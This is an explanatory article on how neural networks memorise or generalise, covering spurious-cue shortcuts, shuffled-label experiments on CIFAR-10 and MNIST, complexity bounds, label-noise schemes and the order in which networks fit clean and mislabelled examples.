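# Memorisation versus generalisation in neural networks: experiments with spurious correlations and shuffled labels

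## Two kinds of memorisation, and why training accuracy does not reveal them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. The network generalises if it also gives correct answers on inputs outside those examples. It memorises, in the loose sense most researchers start with, if it gets the training examples right in a way that does not carry over to new inputs. A network can score perfectly on the training data in either case. To separate the two, researchers deliberately damage the training data, by planting a misleading cue in the inputs or shuffling some of the labels, and see what the network does.

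### Training, loss and accuracy

Most of these experiments use classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list; its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels. The experimenter collects n photographs with their labels and scores the network with a loss, usually the cross-entropy:

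L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w)

Here w stands for the parameters, xᵢ for a photograph, yᵢ for its label, and p for the probability that the network gives to that label. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the given label approaches 1 for every photograph. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training often takes many.

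Training accuracy is the share of training photographs that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among photographs that the experimenter held back from training, normally a random part of the same collection. The chapter *Generalization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the difference with two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to past papers and scores 100% if the exam repeats the old questions. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and scores 90% on both old and new questions.

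A network can memorise the label of every training example only if it has enough parameters, and modern networks have plenty. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For 1,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so about 5,000 parameters would be enough. One of the image classifiers in their experiments had 1.6 million. The proof shows only that suitable parameter settings exist, but in their experiments gradient descent also found such settings, even for random labels.

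Because a network can fit arbitrary labels, a perfect training score is little evidence that it has found a pattern in the real ones. The score would show this if the network were unable to fit arbitrary labels. A perfect score is not a bad sign either, since large networks routinely fit all their training data and still do well on new data.

### Three routes to a perfect score

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture, and most of the camel pictures show desert. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

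*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) divides such a photograph into parts to illustrate a mathematical model. The network can use each part to fit the label in a different way. The pixels of the animal are the core feature. A network that uses them has learned the general rule, which is the relation between picture and label that also holds on new data. The background pixels have a spurious correlation with the label, which means they go with it in this collection but not in general. If the network relies on them instead of the animal, the background is a shortcut. The remaining pixels, such as a patch of sensor noise, vary from one picture to the next and have nothing to do with the species. The network can use these example-specific features to recognise one particular photograph and attach the stored label to it.

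The loss does not distinguish these routes, because it depends only on the probability the network assigns to the given label. The network can raise that probability by using the animal, the grass or the noise.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and 900 have the expected background, which is grass for cows and sand for camels. The cue strength, the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, is then 90%. The other 100 photographs are the exceptions. A network that used only the background would reach 90% training accuracy. To reach 100%, it would also have to store the exceptions.

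| How the network fits the photographs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, same mix of backgrounds | Test accuracy, backgrounds at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the animal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By the background, with the exceptions stored | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| By storing every photograph, and guessing on new ones | 100% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary test can identify the network that stored every training example. It is much less useful for detecting the network that relies on the background as a shortcut, because a network that classifies the animals themselves imperfectly might also score 90%. If every training cow had stood on grass and every camel on sand, the shortcut would have scored 100% on the ordinary test too. Only the randomised-cue test in the last column, where the background cannot help, would then have distinguished the shortcut from the general rule.

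*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have sorted them by the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but no better than chance on pictures that broke the link between object and corner, so it had learned location. The article also describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise hospitals, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

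### Both kinds in one toy task

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, use the term memorisation for two undesirable ways of learning. Heuristic memorisation is learning spurious artefacts, or shortcuts, that go with a label, as when a network maps grass to "cow". Example-level memorisation is learning individual training examples together with their labels, as when a network retains the label of a single odd photograph. This happens, for example, when some of the labels are wrong.

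They illustrated both kinds with three versions of one task. In the plain version, the inputs are points on two concentric circles in a plane, and the label, 0 or 1, indicates which circle a point is on. No straight line separates the circles. The general rule depends on distance from the centre, and a two-layer network can learn the round boundary it requires.

The second version adds one more number to each point, positive for one label and negative for the other. This makes the task trivial, because a flat boundary where the added number is zero separates the classes and the network can ignore the original coordinates. Bansal and colleagues report that the network learned to map the sign to the label.

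In the third version, the experimenters leave the points where they were and shuffle the labels, so neither distance from the centre nor any other shared property predicts a point's class. To fit the labels, the network has to bend its boundary around individual points. Bansal and colleagues remark in a footnote that functions encoding individual data points must be far more complex than functions using a shortcut. Memorising the sign cue thus takes a simpler boundary than the circle of the general rule, while memorising shuffled labels takes a more complex one. Accordingly, the networks' internal activations were nearly uniform in the second version and very varied in the third.

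The circular rule still holds after the sign is added, so a network could use distance, score 100%, and be right about new points whatever their sign. The network used the sign instead because of which solutions training tends to find, and the experimenter needs evidence beyond the training score to show that it did. With shuffled labels, no such alternative is available, so a network that fits them has stored them.

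### What counts as memorisation

Not everyone would call both of these memorisation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Memorization in deep learning* and found no widely adopted definition. Existing definitions were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and many authors used the word to mean learning or fitting.

An influential narrow usage comes from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They gave no formal definition, but took memorisation to be "the behavior exhibited by DNNs [deep neural networks] trained on noise". Their intuition was that brute-force memorisation makes no use of patterns that examples share. Grass behind hundreds of cows is such a pattern, so relying on it would not count as memorisation in this sense. Behaviour on noise does not fully match that intuition, though. When they trained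 networks for one epoch on random labels, from 100 different starting points, some examples were easier to fit than others by more than chance would explain. They took this as a sign that the networks used some shared patterns even with random labels.

Another definition in the survey, Vitaly Feldman's, compares a model trained with a given example to one trained without it. The example counts as memorised to the extent that the first model is more likely to predict its label correctly. This measure also barely detects shortcuts. A model trained without one particular picture of a cow on grass will still label that picture a cow, because it has learned from all the other cows on grass.

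Geirhos and colleagues raise a different objection. A network that has learned "grass means cow" applies this rule to photographs it has never seen, so it does generalise in the ordinary sense. They describe such cases as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". They concede that what counts as intended depends on the observer, and the stars and moons example supports this, because nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. "Shortcut" also lacks a unified definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. The paper proposes a comparative definition, in which one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more, as shown by the model's answers when the two conflict.

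An algorithm can generalise by storing examples. Arpit and colleagues' typical example of a memorising algorithm is k-nearest neighbours, which keeps the entire training set and labels a new input according to the labels of the closest stored inputs. It can predict new data very well, and the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains that under some conditions its predictions approach the best possible as the data grow.

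Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, separate two questions: which feature a learner picks up more easily, and whether it applies features as a rule or judges new inputs by their overall similarity to stored ones. Their test used coloured shapes, but animals can illustrate the same design. A learner sees cows on grass, camels on sand and camels on grass, and must then label a cow on sand. Because camels also appear on grass, the background alone does not determine the label, so a learner that follows a rule answers "cow". A learner that relies on similarity has no clear answer, because the new picture shares its animal with the cows on grass and its background with the camels on sand. In a simple two-dimensional version of the test, neural networks fell between a linear model, which followed the rule, and a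 similarity-based model, and larger networks relied more on similarity.

Research on language models, which learn to predict text, has both narrowed and broadened the meaning of "memorisation". *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) limits the term to "local over-fitting" to individual training strings, which excludes shortcuts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) broadens it to include generalisation, which it calls "intended memorization" to distinguish it from the unintended kind. For example, a model that correctly completes a training example about the value of 2 to the power 100 may be able to calculate the answer rather than recall it.

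Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but it affects how widely a result applies. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, can hinder the fitting of noise without harming learning on real data. This result concerns example-level memorisation, so it gives no reason to expect dropout to stop a network from relying on a spurious cue such as grass. The two-part terminology of Bansal and colleagues makes this difference clear, but it suggests that memorisation is always a fault, which is too strong for the example-level kind. For example, a network can use a rule to form the English past tense "walked", but it has to memorise "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that many realistic tasks require a network to generalise and memorise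 at the same time.

### Why experimenters damage the data

When a network trained on ordinary photographs correctly labels a training picture of a cow on grass, nobody knows whether it recognised the animal, relied on the background or memorised that particular picture. All three would give the same answer. Deliberately corrupting the training data lets the experimenter rule out some of these explanations and know which ones have been removed.

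Suppose she changes the label of one cow on grass to "camel". The animal and the background both still indicate "cow", so a network that returns "camel" must have used something specific to that picture. If she instead relabels a cow on sand, this conclusion does not follow, because the background rule would also give "camel". Returning a wrong label therefore proves that the network memorised the picture only when no available cue also predicts that label. This is a good reason to assign wrong labels at random, so that they match a cue only by chance.

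A planted cue works in the opposite way. The experimenter might add a small blue square to most of the cow pictures and a few of the camel pictures. Where the square and the label disagree, the cue gives the wrong answer, so a network that labels those pictures correctly has either recognised the animal or memorised the label. Testing the network on held-back pictures can then distinguish between the two, since it cannot have memorised the label of a new camel with a blue square. If it calls that picture a cow, it has relied on the square.

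Deliberately damaging the data also allows a clean comparison. Zhang and colleagues stress that randomising the labels leaves everything else unchanged, including the images, the network and its size, and the training settings. If one copy of a network trains on the true labels and another on random ones, any systematic difference between them comes from the labels.

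## How to shuffle labels, and what the basic experiment shows

To shuffle labels, an experimenter goes through the training set once and, with probability p (the shuffled fraction), replaces each label with one drawn at random from the list of classes. She then keeps these labels fixed throughout training. If she drew new ones every epoch, the network could not memorise them, because a label learned in one epoch would usually be wrong in the next. With fixed labels, the network sees each image with the same label every time, and Zhang and colleagues saw it start to fit the labels after several epochs.

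Everything else stays the same as when training on the true labels, and training continues until the network reproduces nearly all the labels, including the false ones. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained for 1,000 epochs or until training accuracy passed 99%. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, stopped at 99 to 100% training accuracy, or at 500 epochs for models that never reached it. Both teams left out explicit regularisation, such as weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), because it can hinder memorisation. Without it, the networks have lower test accuracy than they usually reach.

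The test images keep their correct labels. Strictly, a network trained on shuffled labels would generalise if it did well on new data shuffled in the same way, so Ketha and Ramaswamy call what they measure "generalization to true labels". Keeping the original labels of the shuffled training images also lets the experimenter check the network's prediction for each image against both the label used in training and the true label.

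### Six versions of one dataset

Zhang and colleagues ran the original experiment mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They prepared the data in six ways.

| Condition | What changes | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partially corrupted labels | Each label, with probability p, gives way to a randomly drawn class | The link between picture and label, for some of the images |
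| Random labels | Every label gives way to a random one | The link between picture and label, for all images |
| Shuffled pixels | One rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image | Edges and shapes, though each pixel position still means the same thing in every image |
| Random pixels | A different rearrangement for each image | All spatial structure, leaving only the mix of colours |
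| Gaussian | Random numbers, with the mean and variance of the original images, replace the pixels | The picture itself |

The networks fitted all six. The table below gives the results for random labels and the same networks' test accuracy on the true labels, both without explicit regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The plain networks are not designed specifically for images. ImageNet is a much larger dataset, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

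| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.20% | 0.11% | 59.80% |

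Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for new images, as was inevitable. But training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels, without any change to the training settings. This surprised the experimenters, who had expected training to stall or slow down badly because there was no rule to find. They suspected that some tuning would have brought training accuracy on ImageNet to 100% as well.

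Random pixels and Gaussian noise were easier to fit than real photographs with random labels, in that the loss began to fall sooner. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggested that this is because two images of noise lie far apart, whereas two photographs of cats resemble each other and so are harder to fit when one is labelled "truck" and the other "frog".

When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of p, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. So the networks learned the signal that remained in the labels while also fitting the noise.

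Regularisation did not prevent the networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, Inception still fitted every random label on CIFAR-10 and the plain networks fitted over 99%, although AlexNet failed to converge. The experimenters also gave Inception a new random crop of each picture at every epoch, so that it seldom received exactly the same input twice. It still reached 99.93% training accuracy after they allowed it more epochs. On ImageNet, dropout and weight decay together reduced training accuracy only from 95.20% to 91.18%.

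### Why the result empties a classical guarantee

Before this experiment, a standard explanation of generalisation was that a family of models is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, so if it fits the training data, the fit is unlikely to be a fluke. Rademacher complexity measures this limitation by how well the family can fit labels assigned by coin flips.

Take n inputs x₁ to xₙ and flip a fair coin for each, recording σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then search the family H for the function h whose outputs agree best with the flips, and average its score over all possible flips:

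R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Suppose the functions output only +1 or −1. A function that matches a fraction a of the flips then scores a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. If H contains a single function, it matches half of the flips on average, so the complexity is 0. The complexity reaches its maximum of 1 when H contains a function for every possible pattern of flips, because one of them always matches perfectly.

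The complexity enters a bound on the gap between test and training error. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook by two of Zhang's co-authors, give it in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every function in the family satisfies

test error − training error ≤ 2L · Rₙ(H) + 3 √(log(1/δ) / n)

Here Rₙ(H) is the complexity averaged over possible samples of n inputs, and L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the prediction. When predictions are ±1 and the loss is 0 if right and 1 if wrong, L is ½.

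A family of networks that can fit random labels has a complexity close to 1, so the first term is about 2 × ½ × 1 = 1. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term adds about 0.02. For a network with no training errors, the bound is therefore a test error of at most about 102%, which is uninformative because even a classifier that is always wrong has a test error of 100%.

A tighter calculation would not rescue the approach, because the complexity depends on the inputs and on the family of functions but not on the labels. It has the same value whether the network trains on true labels or random ones. A bound built on it has to be loose enough to cover the network with random labels, whose error jumps by 90 points between training and test. It cannot then certify that the same network, given true labels, will have a gap of only 14 points. (CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the definition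 above has two, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for related two-class problems.)

The older VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, has the same problem. Hardt and Recht explain that the bound based on it typically becomes useless once a model has more parameters than training examples. They also explain that, for linear classifiers, limiting the size of the weights gives a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters and can be informative if the classes lie far enough apart. The experiment rules out an explanation based on everything the network could represent, but not one based on the smaller set of solutions that training actually reaches. However, Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a formal measure by which these enormous models count as simple.

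Their proof that 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n inputs with d values each, mentioned earlier, confirms that the capacity is no accident of one architecture. The construction is short. Choose a direction a and project every input onto it, so that each becomes a single number and no two coincide. Sort the examples by that number and place a threshold just below each one. The network is

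c(x) = Σ wⱼ max(⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0)

where ⟨a, x⟩ is the projection and bⱼ the j-th threshold. Each term stays at zero until the projection passes its threshold. The lowest example therefore activates only one term, and w₁ can be set to give it whatever label one likes. The next example activates two terms, of which the first is already settled, so w₂ fixes its label, and so on up the line. The direction takes d numbers, and the thresholds and weights take n each. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the images were cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the total is 102,352. The small Inception network had about sixteen times as many.

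### Capacity is not behaviour

The experiment shows that networks can memorise their training data when no other solution exists, but not that they do so in general. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the models are "in principle rich enough to memorize the training data". Random labels leave a network no alternative to memorising. True labels also allow it to learn patterns that apply to new images, and the network trained on them classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Storing the training answers and guessing on everything else would have given 10%.

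This combination also occurs outside neural networks. Zhang and colleagues tried kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples and can be solved exactly, like a system of linear equations. One fitted all the training labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and misclassified only 1.2% of new digits.

The experiment leaves open whether a network trained on true labels memorises *some* of its data. Inception got every training image right but about one new image in seven wrong, so it probably fitted part of the training set using details that do not carry over to new images. We cannot tell which part from these two accuracies. The order in which a network fits its examples is better evidence.

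### Whether the new label may be the true one

Anyone who repeats the experiment with partly shuffled labels has to decide whether the random draw can include the correct class. *NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training with faulty labels, calls the draw "symm-inc" if it includes the true label and "symm-exc" if it excludes it. The choice changes both the number of wrong labels and what a network can learn from them.

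Suppose an experimenter has 50,000 images in ten classes and redraws a fraction p = 0.4 of the labels, which is 20,000. If she draws uniformly from all ten classes, about 2,000 images get their true label back and the other 18,000 are wrong. If she excludes the true class, all 20,000 are wrong. In general, with C classes, the share of wrong labels in the dataset is p(C − 1)/C when the true class is included and p when it is excluded.

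These numbers set the baseline for measuring memorisation. If the random labels can include the true class, a model that has learned the general rule perfectly and memorised nothing will match the 30,000 untouched labels and the 2,000 restored by chance, scoring 64% on the training labels, within a few tenths of a point. Any accuracy above that comes from memorisation, and a network that scores 100% has memorised at least 18,000 wrong labels. If the true class is excluded, the baseline is 60%.

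Real networks learn the rule imperfectly, so the rule can contribute at most 64%. A model that memorises no labels and predicts the true class for a share a of images scores (1 − p)a + p/C. For a = 86%, roughly Inception's accuracy with true labels, this is about 56%, so a network with such a rule would have to memorise labels to gain the other 44 points of a perfect score.

Published noise levels are hard to compare because some authors report the share of labels they redrew and others report the share that ended up wrong. Kim and colleagues note that their 10%, 30% and 50% noise levels mean that 9%, 27% and 45% of labels are wrong. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiments, shuffling 100% of the labels in ten classes changes 90% of them. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, report the share of wrong labels,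 so their 40% is equivalent to shuffling about 44%.

Even reviews of the subject confuse random draws that include the true class with draws that exclude it. Each wrong class should have probability p/C in the first case and p/(C − 1) in the second. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, print the formula with C − 1 for both. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also uses C − 1 for a scheme it describes as including the true label. Readers may therefore have to check the code to find out how many labels were wrong in a given experiment.

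The better reason to allow the true class is that excluding it makes the shuffled label informative about the picture's class. Stephenson and colleagues explain this with three classes, a, b and c. If a shuffled label is never the true one, a picture labelled a must belong to b or c. Features that help to predict the false label then also help to recognise the true class, and "memorization is not the only way to solve the problem." If the draw includes the true class, a shuffled label is independent of the picture, so the picture's class does not help to predict it.

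Excluding the true class when redrawing labels matters more when there are fewer classes. If someone knows a picture's true class and that its label was redrawn, the exclusion raises her chance of guessing the new label from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 with three classes, but only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99 with a hundred.

A classifier can learn even when every label is wrong. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) gave a simple linear classifier 500 images of each MNIST digit, each with a randomly chosen wrong label. Using a loss that treats the label as a class to which the image does *not* belong, it correctly classified 56 to 59% of new images when there were ten digits to choose from, and about 95% when there were only three. *libcll* (2024), a software toolkit for this kind of learning, includes a method that reached 91.85% on MNIST and 47.25% on CIFAR-10 with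 neural networks. These methods are designed for wrong labels and ordinary training is not, but the labels contain the same information in both cases. When every label is wrong, a network using class patterns alone minimises cross-entropy by giving the true class a probability of zero and sharing the rest equally among the others, so it has learned to identify the true class even though it rates that class least likely.

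With two classes, giving every example the wrong label only renames the classes and preserves all the information in the labels. If every cow is labelled "camel" and every camel "cow", the network learns to tell the animals apart as easily as before. It fits the training labels perfectly and scores close to 0% on the clean test. A score this far below chance is evidence that the network learned a rule rather than memorised its examples, since memorisation alone would give a score of about 50%.

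Partial flips have the same problem. In a two-class task, flipping 80% of the labels leaves a reversed rule that fits 80% of the data, and only flipping exactly half removes all the information. With C classes, the labels carry no information when a share (C − 1)/C of them is wrong, which is 90% for ten classes. If the random draw excludes the true class, the labels pass that point before every label has been redrawn, and then become informative again. If the draw includes the true class, they reach it only when every label has been redrawn (p = 1).

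### Uniform and class-dependent noise

So far every wrong class has been equally likely. In class-dependent noise, the replacement label depends on the true class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives the example of a dog, which people are more likely to mislabel as a cat than as a fish. A table called a transition matrix describes any such scheme. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j.

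*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes the usual class-dependent scheme for CIFAR-10, which relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps the labels of some cats and dogs. The scheme follows *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which presents class-dependent noise as an approximation to real labelling errors. Human errors also depend on the individual picture, and neither scheme reproduces this.

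Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared the two kinds while testing new loss functions. The accuracies below are for their networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, measured on clean test images and averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 is a related dataset with 100 classes.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.45% | 77.25% |
| Uniform noise, rate 0.4 | 69.69% | 47.75% |
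| Class-dependent noise, rate 0.4 | 75.43% | 45.49% |

On CIFAR-10, the usual scheme for class-dependent noise changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so a rate of 0.4 produces 10,000 wrong labels, against 20,000 for uniform noise at the same rate. Class-dependent noise appears to do less damage there, but the difference could come from either the kind of noise or the amount. In the usual CIFAR-100 scheme, some examples of every class are relabelled as one other class, so both kinds of noise produce the same number of wrong labels, and class-dependent noise did slightly more harm.

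Class-dependent noise is less convenient than uniform noise for measuring memorisation. The birds labelled "airplane" are chosen at random, so a network still has to store them individually. But the wrong label follows a pattern, and a network can learn that bird-like pictures are either "bird" or "airplane" without storing any of them. If it then calls a new bird an airplane, the mistake may come from that pattern or from the likeness between birds and airplanes. As with two classes, once more than half of the birds are labelled "airplane", the best rule for the training labels is to call every bird an airplane. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested uniform noise up to a rate of 0.8 but class-dependent noise only up to 0.4, which is below that point.

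## What to watch while a network fits shuffled labels

After every epoch, the experimenter stops to measure the network. Ordinary training accuracy lumps together the images she relabelled and those she left alone. Because she kept the original labels, she can separate the two groups and record four curves:

- the clean fit, which is the share of correctly labelled training images that the network labels correctly
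- the memorised fraction, which is the share of wrongly labelled training images for which it predicts the wrong label it was given
- the retained fraction, which is the share of those same images for which it predicts the true label
- accuracy on new images with their true labels

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked a plain network with two hidden layers through 200 epochs of training on the MNIST digits. Every replacement label was wrong. The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise level.

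| Labels wrong | Retained fraction, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (epoch) | Memorised fraction reaches 50% | Memorised fraction, epoch 200 | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | epoch 18.2 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | epoch 20.1 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | epoch 20.9 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | epoch 23.2 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

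With 40% of the labels wrong, a network that has learned only the general rule should have an ordinary training accuracy of about 60%, so the 59.1% at epoch 5 was not a poor result. The retained fraction shows that the network had learned the rule, since the network gave the true label to almost all the wrongly labelled digits. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, after test accuracy had peaked.

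A high retained fraction with a low memorised fraction therefore means that the network is using what images of the same class have in common. When the memorised fraction climbs, the network is storing individual labels. The retained fraction must then fall because the network predicts only one label per image, so the fall does not prove that the network has lost the rule. Test accuracy is better evidence of whether it has. In these runs, test accuracy ended close to the share of correct labels, roughly what copying the label of the most similar training digit would give.

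The memorised and retained fractions may not add up to 100%, because the network can also predict a third label. With 80% of the labels wrong, it did this for 36% of the wrongly labelled digits around epoch 16, but only 3% by the end of training.

The memorised fraction also has a chance level. If an experimenter redraws every label from ten classes, even an untrained network will match about a tenth of the wrong ones. Class-dependent noise causes more trouble. When Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of each digit class as the next digit, the network predicted the new label for 21.0% of the relabelled digits after one epoch. However, it made the same mistake almost as often on digits they had not relabelled, and chance alone would have given 19.4%. Their correction is

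κ = (M − M₀) / (1 − M₀)

where M is the memorised fraction and M₀ its chance level. Here κ is (0.210 − 0.194) / 0.806, or about 2%, so the network had memorised almost nothing.

They also confirmed that ordinary training extracts information from labels that are always wrong. When every label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance. When they redrew every label from all ten classes, test accuracy was 10.1%.

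### Why the rule usually comes first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, plotted the same sequence for a much deeper network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. They explained it with the gradient, the quantity that determines each training step. In a linear classifier, image xᵢ contributes

xᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of a class, and yᵢ is 1 if the given label is that class and 0 otherwise. The further the prediction is from the given label, the harder the image pushes on the parameters.

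Suppose 200 of 1,000 images in two classes have the wrong label. At first the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so the gradient of the loss at the output has size 0.5 for every image. Along the direction that separates the classes, the 800 correctly labelled images contribute a total of 400, and the 200 mislabelled images contribute 100 in the opposite direction, so the network learns the rule. Once it gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the gradient has size 0.2 for each correctly labelled image and 0.8 for each mislabelled one. Both groups now total 160 and cancel out. From then on, the network can lower the loss only by using details of individual images.

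Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through both stages when trained on two clusters of points in many dimensions, so the sequence does not require a deep network. It does depend on the training method. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fitted the wrong labels first when each step used the whole training set.

Test accuracy does not always fall later in training, either. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 pictures of each, plus 1,400 pictures of automobiles that each had a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the automobiles. In larger, deeper convolutional networks, it hardly fell and was highest after the network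 had fitted every automobile. The same happened when the randomly labelled pictures were of cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

This limits what the MNIST results show, since they come from a shallow network. It also means that a flat test curve is no evidence that memorisation has yet to begin, which can only be checked by measuring the memorised fraction. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a kernel method exactly, on data in which some labels follow a linear rule and the rest are coin flips. The outcome depended on the balance between the part of the kernel that learns the rule and the part that lets it store exceptions. At one balance, fitting every label gave a lower test error than stopping at any earlier time. How a deep network might reach a similar balance is still an open question.

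### The experiments of 2017

The idea that networks learn patterns first and memorise later owes much to Arpit and colleagues. In their 100 one-epoch runs, they counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all examples were equally hard, the counts would differ only by luck. If the chance of a correct answer were 20%, for example, the network would classify nearly every example correctly between 8 and 32 times in 100. With real data the spread was much wider, and the networks got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong. With random noise in place of the images, luck explained the differences. The spread for real photographs with random labels was in between.

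They took the easy examples as evidence of simple patterns that a network reliably learns in its first epoch. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, later found that even networks of different designs learn real examples in a similar order, but that this similarity disappears on some synthetic datasets. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) reports that the similarity persists with random labels, contrary to Hacohen and colleagues.

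To see how much individual examples matter, Arpit and colleagues also calculated how strongly the average loss would respond to a small change in an example the network had already trained on. Only some examples had a strong influence in real data, but almost all did in random data, as one would expect if the network has to store each one.

To measure the complexity of what a network has learned, they introduced the critical sample ratio. An input x is critical if a slightly altered input x̂ gets a different prediction:

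prediction(x̂) ≠ prediction(x), with no pixel of x̂ more than r away from x

The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs in a dataset that are critical, meaning that a small change to their pixel values can change the network's predicted class. The change to each pixel is limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for a person to notice. A high ratio means that many inputs lie close to a boundary between classes, so the boundaries must wind densely through the data. The calculation does not use the true labels. The search for these changes can miss some critical inputs, so the measured ratio is a lower limit.

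On held-out images, the ratio rose during training and was higher for networks trained on noise. With partly shuffled labels, held-out accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, and the ratio then rose sharply as the network began fitting the noise. This agrees with the toy task described earlier, in which fitting shuffled labels required a more complex boundary than the general rule did.

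Arpit and colleagues trained a separate network for each type and strength of regularisation, once on CIFAR-10 with random labels and once with the real ones. Stronger dropout reduced the final training accuracy on random labels while leaving the best validation accuracy on real data nearly unchanged. Dropout did this better than weight decay or added noise, and worked best combined with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on slightly altered inputs chosen to fool it. Zhang and colleagues had found that ordinary amounts of regularisation barely prevent a network from fitting random labels. The findings are compatible because Arpit and colleagues tried dropout rates as high as 0.9.

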